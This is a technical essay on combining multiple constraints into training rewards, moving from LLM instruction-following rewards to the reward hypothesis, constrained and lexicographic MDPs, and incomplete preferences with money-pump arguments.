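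Giving harder constraints more weight, an obvious remedy, did no better than equal weights for the DeepSeek model when Li and colleagues tried it with unit tests. They judged difficulty by grouping the tests according to how often models of different ability passed them. With the harder tests weighted more, the model solved 40.4% of problems in one attempt and 55.3% within 16.

A designer could also shift weight during training towards whichever constraints the model currently fails. The weights would then reflect the model's progress rather than the user's priorities. An impossible constraint, or a faulty check that rejects every response, would also keep gaining weight.

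Another option is to let the judge decide how the criteria combine. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with checklists of 7 to 20 criteria. In the explicit version, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, checked each criterion separately, and a formula added the results with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.8 for avoiding a pitfall. In the implicit version, the judge read all the criteria and gave the response a single score from 1 to 10.

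| Criteria written by | Medical score, weighted sum | Medical score, single mark | Science accuracy, weighted sum | Science accuracy, single mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.256 | 0.311 | 0.333 ± 0.050 | 0.386 ± 0.041 |
| GPT-4o | 0.298 | 0.319 | 0.303 ± 0.020 | 0.366 ± 0.019 |

The medical scores come from HealthBench, where a model marks answers against clinician-written criteria, and the science figures come from multiple-choice questions. The single mark did better in all four comparisons. With GPT-4o's criteria, training with the weighted sum left science accuracy unchanged at 0.303. The ± figures give the spread over four evaluations of each trained model.

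Gunjal and colleagues conclude that a judge balances the criteria for each prompt better than fixed weights do. A judge can allow for interactions, such as ignoring a caption when there is no table. But the judge also gives a single mark with all the criteria in front of it, whereas the fixed-weight version combines many isolated decisions, and this difference alone could make the single mark more reliable. In a separate test of the single mark, removing the weights from the criteria hardly changed the medical score, from 0.372 to 0.376.

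Nobody can inspect the rule behind the single mark. A designer who wants the source to matter more than length can write that down, but can't be sure the judge will apply it. Gunjal and colleagues also compared the single mark with a judge that gave an overall mark without any criteria. In the first version of their paper, the single mark's best relative advantage was 28% on the medical test and 13% on the science test. In the version presented at the ICLR conference, the figures were 31% and 7%.

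### Learning more from failed responses

Both rules discard information about which constraints a response met, but Zhang and colleagues' method, Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR), uses it. When a response fails some constraints, HiR deletes those constraints from the prompt and treats the response as a full success on the rest.

Summary A, for example, becomes a correct answer to a request for a short French summary, and B to a request for a summary that names its source. The training algorithm doesn't have to rank A against B, because each succeeds at a different task. Under the original prompt, both still get an all-pass reward of zero. Each response therefore becomes more likely under the prompt it satisfies and less likely under the one it fails, which teaches the model what the constraint it failed to meet requires.

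HiR samples six responses to each prompt and replays two failed ones. Early in training, it favours responses the model was uncertain about while writing, and later those that met more constraints. Responses met every constraint more often than with the pass-rate reward in all 21 comparisons, by an average of 3.2 points. Replaying failed responses chosen at random produced about three fifths of that gain, so most of the benefit comes from rewriting the prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the softer constraints in both training and testing, but the gains also appear on benchmarks that programs check.

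*Rubrics to Tokens* keeps the prompt and assigns credit within the response. A separate model estimates how relevant each token, a word or part of a word, is to each constraint. If a response contains the forbidden word "ride", for instance, that word and its neighbours receive most of the penalty. The method gives relevant tokens a positive score when the response meets the constraint and a negative one when it doesn't. It normalises the scores within the response, averages them over the constraints, and adds half of the result to the ordinary advantage.

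This works only for constraints that particular words satisfy or violate. If every word is equally relevant, as when a summary is in the wrong language, the normalisation removes the token-level signal, and only the ordinary advantage can correct the mistake.

Across 12 comparisons, token-level credit raised complete satisfaction by an average of 1.8 points under the all-pass reward and 3.2 points under the pass-rate reward. The average gap between the two rules shrank from 2.2 points to 0.9, partly because the pass-rate run on Llama stayed stable. The extra model increased computing time by 8.5%. The credit must be accurate, though. With random relevance scores, Qwen3-4B scored 70.4 on IFEval, compared with 83.0 under the all-pass reward alone.

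### How often a full pass turns up

Partial credit should help most when full passes are too rare to learn from, but none of the four comparisons focused on that case. Before training, the model used by He and colleagues met every item on 51% of the test prompts. After GRPO training, Li and colleagues' DeepSeek model solved about 77% of its training problems at least once under either reward. Only 97 of the 3,521 problems were solved under one reward but not the other, so the pass-rate reward didn't lead the model to solve many problems that it missed under the all-pass reward.

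If exactly one response in a group of 16 is a full pass, the all-pass reward gives it an advantage of +3.87, so even occasional full passes have a strong effect. They become rarer as the lists of constraints get longer and harder. In Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues' tests, an untrained model met every constraint less than 10% of the time once a prompt had four. With five constraints, the model trained with standard GRPO met them all about 12% of the time, and a version with the fixed measure and the bounded curve did so about 20% of the time. Both trained models were trained on the pass rate, so these figures don't show how well the all-pass reward would have worked.

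Before choosing a rule, a designer can sample groups of responses from the starting model and count how many groups contain at least one response that meets every constraint. If most do, and a partly successful response is worth little to the user, the all-pass reward is a reasonable choice. If few do, training needs partial credit or a method such as HiR to get started.

The hybrid reward from He et al. makes this adjustment automatically. In a group without a full pass, the reward is half the pass rate. Normalisation removes the factor of a half, so the advantages match those from the pass rate. When a group includes a full pass, the advantages move towards those of the all-pass reward. For A, B, C and D, they are −0.24, −0.73, −0.73 and +1.70, so A now becomes slightly less likely, though it still ranks above B and C.

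A designer can also switch rules partway through training. Li and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model on the pass rate for 256 steps and on the all-pass reward for the remaining 512. The model solved 40.6% of the test problems in one attempt and 57.8% in 16, almost exactly the same as when it was trained on the all-pass reward from the start.

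## Tasks that unfold over time: preferences a scalar reward cannot express

A language model in training usually receives one reward, when its response is finished. A taxi, a robot or a software agent takes many actions in a row and can receive a reward after each one. A reinforcement learning algorithm adds up the rewards from a run, often giving later ones less weight, to get a total called the return. It searches for the policy with the highest return, averaged over the chance events that might occur. A rule such as taking the minimum score is easy to apply to a finished response, but there may be no per-step rewards that express the same preference when summed and averaged in this way.

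*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) describes a robot taxi with three time steps left before it must recharge. A ride within neighbourhood A or within neighbourhood B takes one step, and so does the drive from A to B. Starting in A, the taxi can give three rides in A, one in each neighbourhood, or two in B, for totals of (3, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2). An owner who wants to serve both neighbourhoods would choose (1, 1). In a weighted sum with weight a for rides in A and b for rides in B, (1, 1) beats (3, 0) only if b is more than 2a, and it beats (0, 2) only if a is more than b. No positive weights satisfy both conditions.

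The product and the minimum of the two totals are both highest at (1, 1). But neither can be split into a fixed reward for each ride, because a ride in B is worth more to this owner if the taxi has already given one in A.

### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. The hypothesis concerns which goals a reward can express. Whether maximising a scalar reward is enough to produce intelligence is a separate dispute. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out which preferences the hypothesis holds for. They considered preferences between gambles over histories, where a history is the full sequence of an agent's observations and actions.

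Four of their conditions are the axioms of expected utility theory. Completeness (the person can compare any two gambles) and transitivity are familiar from the additive value theorem. Independence requires that if A is better than B, then a gamble that gives A with some probability and C otherwise is better than one that gives B with the same probability and C otherwise. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble that gives either A or C is as good as B.

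Under these four axioms, every history has a utility. A designer can then define the reward for a step as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far, so that the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But calculating a reward may require remembering the whole history so far, and standard algorithms assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

For that, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. If we put the same step t at the start of two histories, the difference in value between them must shrink by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on t. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when some Markov reward r and discount γ give

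u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where h is the rest of the history. If γ is always 1, utility is the plain sum of the rewards.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) starts from memoryless preferences, a condition that is easier to check. Preferences are memoryless if the ranking of possible futures never depends on the past. If they also satisfy the four axioms, each step has a reward and a positive multiplier, possibly larger than 1, on everything that follows. A stronger condition, additivity, fixes the multiplier at 1.

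Memorylessness is preferential independence applied to time. It requires that a preference between two options not depend on the past events they share. The taxi owner's preferences violate this requirement. If the taxi could give its last ride in either neighbourhood, the owner would want it in B after a ride in A, but in A after a ride in B.

The designer can fix this by adding a list of the neighbourhoods the taxi has already served to its state. A reward of 1 for the ride that completes the pair then expresses the owner's goal. Whether a Markov reward can express a goal therefore depends partly on what the state includes.

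Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, show that efficient algorithms can decide whether a Markov reward can express a given task and construct one if it can. Bowling and colleagues discuss a goal from that paper in which the agent must take different actions in two states, but it doesn't matter which action it takes in which state. No Markov reward can express this goal, because the right reward for an action in one state would depend on what the policy does in the other.

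### Utility before or after averaging

A designer with several objectives and a non-linear utility function also has to decide whether to apply the function before or after averaging over runs. Suppose a fair coin determines whether a run ends with totals of (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the utility is min(x, y), the smaller total. The average totals are (0.5, 0.5), so applying the utility after averaging gives 0.5. Researchers call this criterion scalarised expected returns (SER). Each run has a utility of 0, so applying the utility before averaging gives 0. This criterion is called expected scalarised returns (ESR). The two criteria agree if the utility is a weighted sum of the totals.

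*Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) recommends the utility of expected returns for a commuter who cares about average travel time over months, and the expected utility of returns for a patient who will have a treatment only once. A repeated task can call for either criterion. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) points out that someone planning a regular journey might want to balance cost, time and comfort on every trip, or only on average.

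How a designer should average over runs depends on whether a surplus in one run can make up for a shortage in another. Invitations that each lack either the time or the place are no more useful together than separately, so the designer should average the utility of each invitation. A taxi owner, however, might accept serving only A today and only B tomorrow.

Applying a utility function to expected returns can violate the independence axiom. If the utility is the minimum, (1, 0) for certain and (0, 1) for certain are both worth 0, so independence requires a coin toss between them to be worth 0 too. But the toss has expected returns of (0.5, 0.5), which makes it worth 0.5. A taxi owner whose results accumulate over a hundred days can respect the axiom by treating all hundred days as one outcome. If a fair coin decides which of two neighbourhoods gets each day's ride, the smaller of their totals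 after a hundred days averages about 46. That is 0.46 per day, close to the 0.5 from taking the minimum of the expected returns.

### When there is no best policy

With a non-linear utility, a task may have no best policy. Rodriguez-Soto gives conditions that guarantee one for tasks with finitely many states and actions. For the utility of expected returns, it is enough for the utility function to be continuous, because the achievable expected returns form a closed, bounded region and a continuous function reaches a maximum on such a region. The best policy then needs no memory, but it may have to choose actions at random, and it may be best only from a particular starting state.

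A utility that always rises with each objective does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists. Suppose a policy earns (1, 0) with probability p and (0, 1) otherwise, and the utility of expected returns (x, y) is x/2 + y, plus a bonus of 1 if x is above zero. The utility is 2 − p/2 for every positive p, but only 1 when p is zero. For any positive p, a smaller positive p does better, so no policy is optimal. A designer who asks for "at least some" attention to a minor objective can create this problem. Requiring x to be at least 0.05 solves it, because p = 0.05 is then best.

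Maximizing expected utility can lead an agent to postpone an action forever. In another of Rodriguez-Soto's examples, an agent chooses between rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1000) at every step, forever, and each step counts a tenth as much as the one before. The utility is the sum of the two totals if both are above zero, and slightly negative otherwise. The agent has to take the small reward at least once, but it gains by waiting. Taking it only at the first step gives a utility of about 112, only at the second about 1,011, and only at the third about 1,101. There is no best time to take it, and never taking it gives a negative utility. A deadline removes this problem because a fixed number of steps leaves only finitely many plans to compare.

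The best plan can also seem to change partway through. Suppose an agent first earns (1, 0) and then chooses between (2, 20) and (3, 1), with utility √(x² + 1) + y/20. From the start, choosing (3, 1) is better, by 4.17 to 4.16. At the second step, (2, 20) is better if the agent counts only future rewards, by 3.24 to 3.21, so no policy is best from both starting points. An agent that also counted the (1, 0) it already had would still prefer (3, 1). Rodriguez-Soto shows that this conflict cannot arise if the utility is a weighted sum or, when the utility applies to expected returns, any increasing function of a weighted sum.

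### Remembering past rewards

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an example in which such a memory doubles the average utility. The agent first receives either (4, 0) or (0, 4), each with probability one half. It then chooses one of the same two rewards, and its utility is the smaller of its two totals. An agent that remembers its first reward chooses the other one and always ends with (4, 4), for a utility of 4. An agent without memory balances the totals only half the time, so it averages 2, even if it chooses at random.

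The example conflicts with a theorem in Rodriguez-Soto's paper. The theorem says that, for any continuous utility function, some memoryless policy has expected utility at least as high as any other policy's, provided that memoryless policies can produce every possible return. In the example they can, because a memoryless agent that chooses at random can end with any possible total, including (4, 4). But it can't end with (4, 4) every time, and expected utility depends on how often each return occurs.

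Ordinary algorithms value a state only by the rewards still to come. Peng and colleagues extend the standard equation for this, the Bellman equation, to include past rewards. Let V(s, R, t) be the best achievable expected utility in state s, with accumulated rewards R and t steps left. When no steps are left, V is the utility of R. Before that, leaving out discounting,

V(s, R, t) = max over actions a of E[V(s′, R + r(s, a), t − 1)],

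where r(s, a) is the reward vector for action a, and E averages over the possible next states s′. Suppose the utility is the product of two totals. Future rewards of (1, 1) then look better than (10, 0), whose product is zero. But an agent that already has (0, 10) should choose (10, 0), because the final totals of (10, 10) are worth 100, compared with 11 for (1, 11).

Tracking R can take a lot of computation because R can have a huge number of values. Peng and colleagues round it to a grid and prove that the resulting policy is close to optimal when the utility is smooth and the number of objectives is fixed. Rounding is riskier when the utility has a hard threshold, since a tiny error can turn a pass into a fail. If each constraint only has to be achieved once, such as serving a neighbourhood, the agent only has to remember which constraints it has met, so it doesn't need to round.

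Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent that bases its actions on past rewards must still receive rewards after training ends. A video game can easily provide them, but a robot's training rewards may have depended on motion-capture sensors or thermal cameras that its workplace lacks. A language-model agent can usually see what it has written so far, but it may not know which constraints a judge would count as met.

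Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the missing rewards. In their example, the model would predict the average of (4, 0) and (0, 4), which is (2, 2). This prediction still wouldn't show which objective was behind, so the agent would average 2. They then add a different first action that leads to a guaranteed total of (3, 3). An agent with access to the true rewards should ignore this option and earn 4, but one with only the predictions should take it and earn 3. So if the true rewards won't be available after training, the designer should use the predicted rewards during training too.

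### Limits on average cost

Many tasks have one objective to maximise and a limit on something else, such as energy use or the rate of complaints. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises its expected reward while keeping one or more expected costs within limits. Suppose action a has reward 1 and cost 1, action b has reward 0 and cost 0, and the average cost may be at most 0.5. A policy that chooses a with probability p has an average reward and an average cost of p, so the best allowed policy chooses each action half the time.

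The obvious way to turn this into one reward is to subtract a penalty λ for each unit of cost. The policy's average reward is then (1 − λ)p.

| Penalty λ | Best policy under the penalised reward | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Always a | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Every mixture is tied | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Above 1 | Always b | 0 | 0 |

No fixed penalty singles out the equal mixture. With a penalty of exactly 1, the mixture scores the same as always choosing a, which breaks the limit. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, shows that whenever the solution to a constrained task has to choose at random, the ideal penalty leaves infinitely many policies tied, and many of them don't solve the task.

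An adjusted multiplier changes the penalty during training, raising λ when the cost is above the limit and lowering it when below. After each round, the designer adds η(cost − 0.5) to λ, where η is the step size, and resets λ to zero if it becomes negative. With η = 0.2 and λ starting at 0, a learner that always picks the better action chooses a for ten rounds, until λ reaches 1 and the two actions tie. If it chooses b in a tie, it then alternates between b and a.

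The average cost is 0.55 after 100 rounds and 0.505 after 1,000. This follows from a general bound. Each round raises λ by at least η times the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, so after N rounds the average excess is at most λ/(ηN), which tends to zero as long as λ stays bounded. If the learner finds the best policy for the current λ in every round, a similar calculation shows that the gap between the average reward and the best reward possible within the limit is at most proportional to η. Training a large neural network rarely finds the best policy in every round.

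The bound applies to the average over rounds. In the example, each round's policy either always chooses a or always chooses b, so the final policy is not the solution. The designer can save the policies from many rounds and pick one at random for each run. Szepesvári describes a version in which the policy changes gradually and the multiplier adapts faster, but notes that the theorem motivating it doesn't strictly apply to constrained problems. With very small steps, the multiplier would oscillate around 1 and the probability of choosing a would oscillate around 0.5, without either settling.

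A limit on the average cost also doesn't limit the cost of any particular run. Under the best policy, half the actions have a cost of 1. If that cost stands for leaking a customer's data, the limit should be zero. This rules out action a completely, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it never occurs.

An average limit can also make the correct action depend on unrelated runs. In an example from Szepesvári, some runs start in a left-hand state and the rest in a right-hand state, and only the first step counts. On the right, the agent earns a reward of 1 and gains one safety point. On the left, it can stay and earn nothing, or move, which earns 1 but loses a safety point. The average number of safety points across all runs must not fall below zero. If half the runs start on the left, the agent may always move. If three quarters do, it may move in only a third of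 those left-hand runs, and if all do, it may never move.

Constrained goals therefore conflict with the axioms, as Bowling and colleagues show with their own example. In the example of a and b, b is better than a because a breaks the limit. Independence then implies that b is also better than an equal mixture of the two, but the mixture stays within the limit and earns more than b. Continuity also fails, because b ranks between the mixture and a, so some gamble between those two should be exactly as good as b. But the mixture itself is better than b, and any gamble that adds an extra chance of a exceeds the limit and is worse than b.

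Szepesvári notes that random choice also makes decisions hard to account for. But requiring a policy that never randomises can give much worse results. Checking whether such a policy can stay within the limits is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every large case. If policies may randomise, linear programming can answer the question when all the rewards use the same discount.

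### Strict priorities

Some designers want no trade-off between a more important constraint and a less important one. Suppose language matters most for the summaries, then naming the source, then length. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce this order for finished summaries. A summary in French that fails the other two constraints scores 4, while one that meets those two but isn't in French scores 3.

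The weights fail once small differences in probability matter, because however large the weight on French, a small enough gap will make the weighted sum disagree with a strict priority. Suppose policy P writes 91% of its summaries in French but never meets the other two constraints, while policy Q writes 90% in French and always meets the other two. A strict priority on the chance of writing in French ranks P first, but the weighted sum is 3.64 for P and 6.6 for Q. For the sum to rank P first, the weight on French would have to exceed 300, or three million if the gap were one in a million.

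Weights can still make the right policy optimal for a particular task. Rodriguez-Soto considers an agent whose actions earn (1, 1), (1, 0) or (0, 1), where the first objective has priority. No weighted sum ranks all random mixtures of these actions correctly, but 10x + y does put (1, 1) first. The same approach works for any task with finitely many states and actions, because such a task has finitely many policies that use neither memory nor chance, and one of them always maximizes the weighted sum. A large enough weight therefore makes even the smallest gap between these policies in the first objective outweigh their differences in the others. But the designer rarely knows that gap in advance, and with a weight in the millions, sampling errors in the first objective would hide differences in the others.

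Dropping continuity allows the reward to be a vector. The mathematician Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other three axioms correspond to a list of utilities, which a person compares in order, looking at a later one only if all the earlier ones tie. This is called a lexicographic order, after the way dictionaries arrange words. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extend the result to sequences of events. If preferences are also memoryless, each event e has a reward vector r(e) and a matrix Γ(e), and the utility of e followed by a sequence τ is

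u(e, then τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ).

The entries of Γ above the diagonal are zero, so future results on a lower-priority objective never affect a higher-priority one.

Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how many utilities the list needs. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two are enough when one outcome is so bad that any gamble that risks it is worse than every gamble that doesn't, and preferences over the remaining outcomes satisfy continuity. The agent first maximises the probability of avoiding that outcome. Among equally safe policies, it maximises expected reward.

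Agents with lexicographic rewards are easier to work with than agents with constraints. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a finite, suitably discounted task with lexicographic rewards has a deterministic, memoryless policy that is optimal from every starting state, as with a scalar reward. A constrained task may have no such policy. The researchers attribute the difference to constrained goals violating independence, which lexicographic goals satisfy.

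The two approaches also express different goals. In the example of a and b, an agent with a strict priority on low cost always chooses b and earns no reward, while the constraint allows a reward of 0.5. Shakerinava and colleagues compare routes to a target past an unsafe area. Under the priority order, the agent takes the longer, safe route, as it does under a constraint that allows no time in the area. Under a penalty, or a constraint with some tolerance, it can take a shortcut through the area.

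Shakerinava and colleagues accept that objectives nobody would trade off may be uncommon. A delivery robot with a strict priority on avoiding collisions would give up all its deliveries to make a one-in-a-million chance of collision slightly smaller. Since estimated collision probabilities rarely tie exactly, its second objective, making deliveries, might hardly ever affect its choices. One remedy is to treat small differences as ties, and they cite a 2015 algorithm by Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib that allows each objective some slack.

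### How general the limits are

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, by Skalse and Abate, shows that these failures are typical of non-linear goals. They consider goals that rank all policies by their expected returns on several objectives. If no weighted sum of the original rewards reproduces such a ranking, no other scalar Markov reward does either.

Except in degenerate cases, a scalar Markov reward therefore cannot express a strict priority order, the minimum of the expected returns, the number of objectives that reach a threshold, or the maximum of one objective subject to a limit on another. In one degenerate case, the same objective always has the lowest return, so a reward for that objective alone expresses the minimum.

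A second theorem covers attitudes to risk. Someone might prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. In expected utility theory, a curved utility function can represent this caution. Skalse and Abate show that changing the rewards for individual steps can't do this in general. If two Markov rewards rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions the same way, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their returns differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor, neither of which affects how an agent ranks gambles.

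They also consider instructions about what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". If the environment is known, a designer can work out which states allow a return and penalise the rest. But no single ordinary reward expresses the instruction in every environment, because the same state may allow a return in one environment but not in another.

None of these results rules out using an all-pass reward, a product or a table of utilities for a single response. The theorem about risk has an exception for tasks shaped like a tree, in which each state can be reached in only one way. Generating a response with a language model is such a task, because the text so far records every word chosen. The training algorithm can wait until the response is finished and then apply any function to its satisfaction vector. Skalse and Abate object that using the exception requires detailed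 knowledge of the environment, which a designer has for text generation.

A fixed reward for each response still cannot express goals that compare averages across many responses. Suppose a company wants to maximize its assistant's lowest pass rate across languages. If the rates are 90% in French and 60% in Welsh, improving French gains nothing, but if training pushes Welsh above French, improving French raises the lowest rate. The value of a good French response therefore depends on the policy's pass rates in other languages.

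The theorems also concern the ranking of all policies, not only the choice of the best one. Skalse and Abate note that every policy that uses neither memory nor randomness is optimal under some Markov reward. They focus on the full ranking because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. A weighted sum would do no harm if it misordered only policies that training never produces. Skalse and Abate leave open how much an agent can lose when a scalar reward only approximates the real goal.

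Such goals can still guide training if the algorithm keeps the objectives separate. Skalse and Abate suggest that when the goal is a smooth function of the expected returns, an algorithm can calculate how a small change in the policy affects that function and adjust the policy to improve it. In effect, the algorithm uses a weighted sum whose weights change as the policy does. If the company's goal were the product of the two pass rates, the current weights would be 0.9 for Welsh and 0.6 for French, so a small improvement in Welsh would count one and a half times as much as an equal one in French. The weights would move closer together as the two rates did.

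## Incomparable is not equal: preferences with gaps

Someone with a strict priority order violates continuity but can still compare any two options. Dominance violates completeness because it leaves A and B unranked, and B and C too. The standard definitions start from a single relation, "at least as good as". A person strictly prefers x to y if x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x (Hamadi and Kaci, 2019, *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures*). The person is indifferent if each is at least as good as the other. If neither is, x and y are incomparable, and the person's preferences have a gap.

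A user who can't say whether summary A or B is better may be in one of three situations. The two may be equally good for the user. One may be better, but the user doesn't know which, perhaps because they don't yet know whether they will need the source. Or the user may know everything relevant, and there is still no fact about which is better. More information would help only in the second situation.

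### The small-improvement test

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* includes the philosopher Joseph Raz's comparison of a successful career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist. Suppose neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, so if it isn't, the original careers were not equally good.

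To apply this test to the summaries, suppose A contains a spelling mistake and A⁺ is the same summary without it. A user who considers A and B equally good should prefer A⁺ to B. If the user prefers A⁺ to A but still has no preference between A⁺ and B, A and B were not tied.

The test can rule out a tie but can't establish one, because the improvement may be too large. With only two constraints, for example, a response that meets one can improve only by meeting both, and it then dominates a response that meets only the other. Detecting a gap between the original two responses takes a smaller improvement, such as correcting a spelling mistake.

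A user who doesn't know which summary is better may also fail to prefer A⁺ to B, so the test doesn't rule out ignorance. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, replies with an example about taste. To one person, a cup of coffee tastes neither better nor worse than a cup of jasmine tea, and a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee. This person doesn't seem to be missing any information, since they are the authority on how drinks taste to them. Users have less authority over which summary will serve them better, so ignorance is a more plausible explanation in their case.

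Chang also gives an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of a particular pair. With a high enough salary, a legal career would be better than a given career in philosophy, and with a low enough salary it would be worse. Suppose that one extra dollar can never turn the legal career from worse to better. Then at some salary in between, it is neither better nor worse. The careers can't be equally good at that salary, because then 50 cents less would make the legal career worse and 50 cents more would make it better, so one extra dollar would turn it from worse to better.

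This resembles the paradox in which losing one hair never makes a man bald. Some philosophers, including John Broome, conclude that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, so in hard cases it is neither true nor false that one option is better. Chang also denies that the options are simply tied, but she rejects vagueness as the explanation and argues that such options can be "on a par", a fourth way of comparing alongside better, worse and equally good.

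The test also assumes that anything better than A is better than whatever ties with A. Someone could reject this assumption and keep the tie between A and B, but their preferences would then violate transitivity. *Small amendment arguments* works out exactly which rationality conditions must hold for the test to reveal a gap.

### Why a gap cannot count as a tie

If a designer treats every unranked pair as equally good, then A equals B and B equals C, so A should equal C. But A dominates C. *Why Not Subagents?* makes the same point about someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. A utility function that gives pepperoni a higher value than mushroom cannot give anchovy the same value as both.

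Any score that puts A above C must therefore put B above or below at least one of them. The pass rate, for example, puts A above B.

Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rational preferences need not be complete or transitive, as long as they satisfy Suzumura consistency. This condition forbids any chain in which each option is at least as good as the next but the last is strictly better than the first. When A is strictly better than C and B is not ranked against either, treating the gaps as ties violates even this condition, because C would be at least as good as B, and B at least as good as A. Leaving the pairs unranked creates no such chain.

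### A set of utility functions

Economists have extended expected utility theory to preferences with gaps. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version of the theory that doesn't assume completeness. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, showed that preferences satisfying the other standard axioms correspond to a set U of utility functions. Gamble x is at least as good as gamble y exactly when

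E[u(x)] ≥ E[u(y)] for every u in U,

where E is the average over the gamble's possible outcomes. If every function in the set gives x at least as high an average as y, and at least one gives it a higher average, x is better. If every function gives them the same average, they are tied. If one function favours x and another favours y, there is a gap. The theorem requires the possible outcomes to form a compact metric space, and any finite list does, including the eight satisfaction vectors for three constraints.

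The set of functions acts like a committee that ranks two gambles only when no member objects. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) notes that some decision-makers do consist of several agents, each with their own utility function. If each member's judgements satisfy transitivity and independence, it is easy to check that the committee's unanimous judgements do too, but proving that every preference with gaps has such a committee is harder.

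When there are finitely many outcomes, the reason is geometric. Each gamble can be written as a list of probabilities, one per outcome. Independence implies that whether x is at least as good as y depends only on the direction of the difference between their lists. With a suitable form of continuity, the differences for which x is at least as good as y form a closed convex cone, a region that contains the sums and positive multiples of its members. Any such cone consists of the points on the correct side of every flat surface in some collection. Each surface corresponds to a utility function, and complete preferences need only one.

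More than one set of functions can represent the same preferences. For example, adding the average of two functions already in the set doesn't change the preferences, because the average ranks two options the same way whenever both functions agree on them. Dubra and colleagues show that the set is unique apart from changes of this kind. Aumann (1964) corrected a theorem from the original paper that does not always hold in the infinite case. The theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or if a continuity assumption is strengthened.

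A set of functions can also represent uncertainty about how much a partial success is worth. The two sets of weights compared earlier give B values of 0.6 and 0.8. A user whose set includes both would trade B for a gamble between complete success and complete failure if the chance of success were above 80%, refuse if it were below 60%, and have no preference in between. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) discusses Aumann's example of someone who prefers cocoa to a gamble between coffee and tea when coffee is likely, but prefers the gamble when tea is likely. This person may have no preference over a range of probabilities, rather than switching at an exact one.

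### Dominance and narrower sets of weights

Dominance is the special case in which the set contains every weighted sum with positive weights. If one response dominates another, all of these sums give it a higher score. If a response is worse than the other on some constraint, a sum that puts nearly all its weight on that constraint gives it a lower score.

Designers can fill in some gaps without choosing exact weights by ruling out weights that users would reject.

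| Weights allowed | A and B | B and C | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any positive weights | Gap | Gap | A better |
| Source worth more than length | Gap | B better | A better |
| Source worth less than length and language together | A better | Gap | A better |
| Both restrictions | A better | B better | A better |
| Equal weights (pass rate) | A better | Tie | A better |

A user can often say that naming the source matters more than keeping to the length limit, even if they can't say how much more. That answer is enough to rank B above C. If the user also says that the source matters less than length and language together, the two answers are enough to rank all three summaries.

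Weighted sums still treat some gambles as tied when a user might not. One example is the choice between two policies for writing invitations, X and Y, where only X ever includes both the time and the place in the same invitation. If the designer adds one utility function that favours X and another that favours Y, the policies become incomparable instead of tied. The ranking of single invitations stays the same as long as both functions assign more utility when each constraint is met.

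A set of utility functions also resolves a puzzle from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Suppose A and B each contain a spelling mistake, and A⁺ and B⁺ are the corrected versions. The first gamble gives A⁺ if a coin lands heads and B⁺ if it lands tails. The second gives B on heads and A on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the user has no preference between the two results. But if every function assigns higher utility to the corrected version of each summary, every function also gives the first gamble a higher average utility, so the user should prefer it.

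Hare reaches the same conclusion. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends it and argues against the rule that nobody has to prefer gamble A to gamble B if B is certain not to give a worse result than A.

### The money pump

To act on preferences with gaps, an agent needs a rule for choosing between unranked options. A rule that permits only an option that is best or tied for best permits neither A nor B. A more permissive rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls maximization, allows any option as long as no available alternative is better.

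The main objection to gaps is that this rule can leave an agent worse off. Suppose the agent has A and can exchange it for B, and then B for C. The rule permits each exchange because neither summary in the pair is better. The agent ends up with C, although it could have kept A, which dominates C.

The agent need not make both exchanges and might stop at B. In a money-pump argument, an otherwise rational agent pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew every offer in advance. Gustafsson constructs a case in which, given certain premises, an agent with preference gaps must pay in this way.

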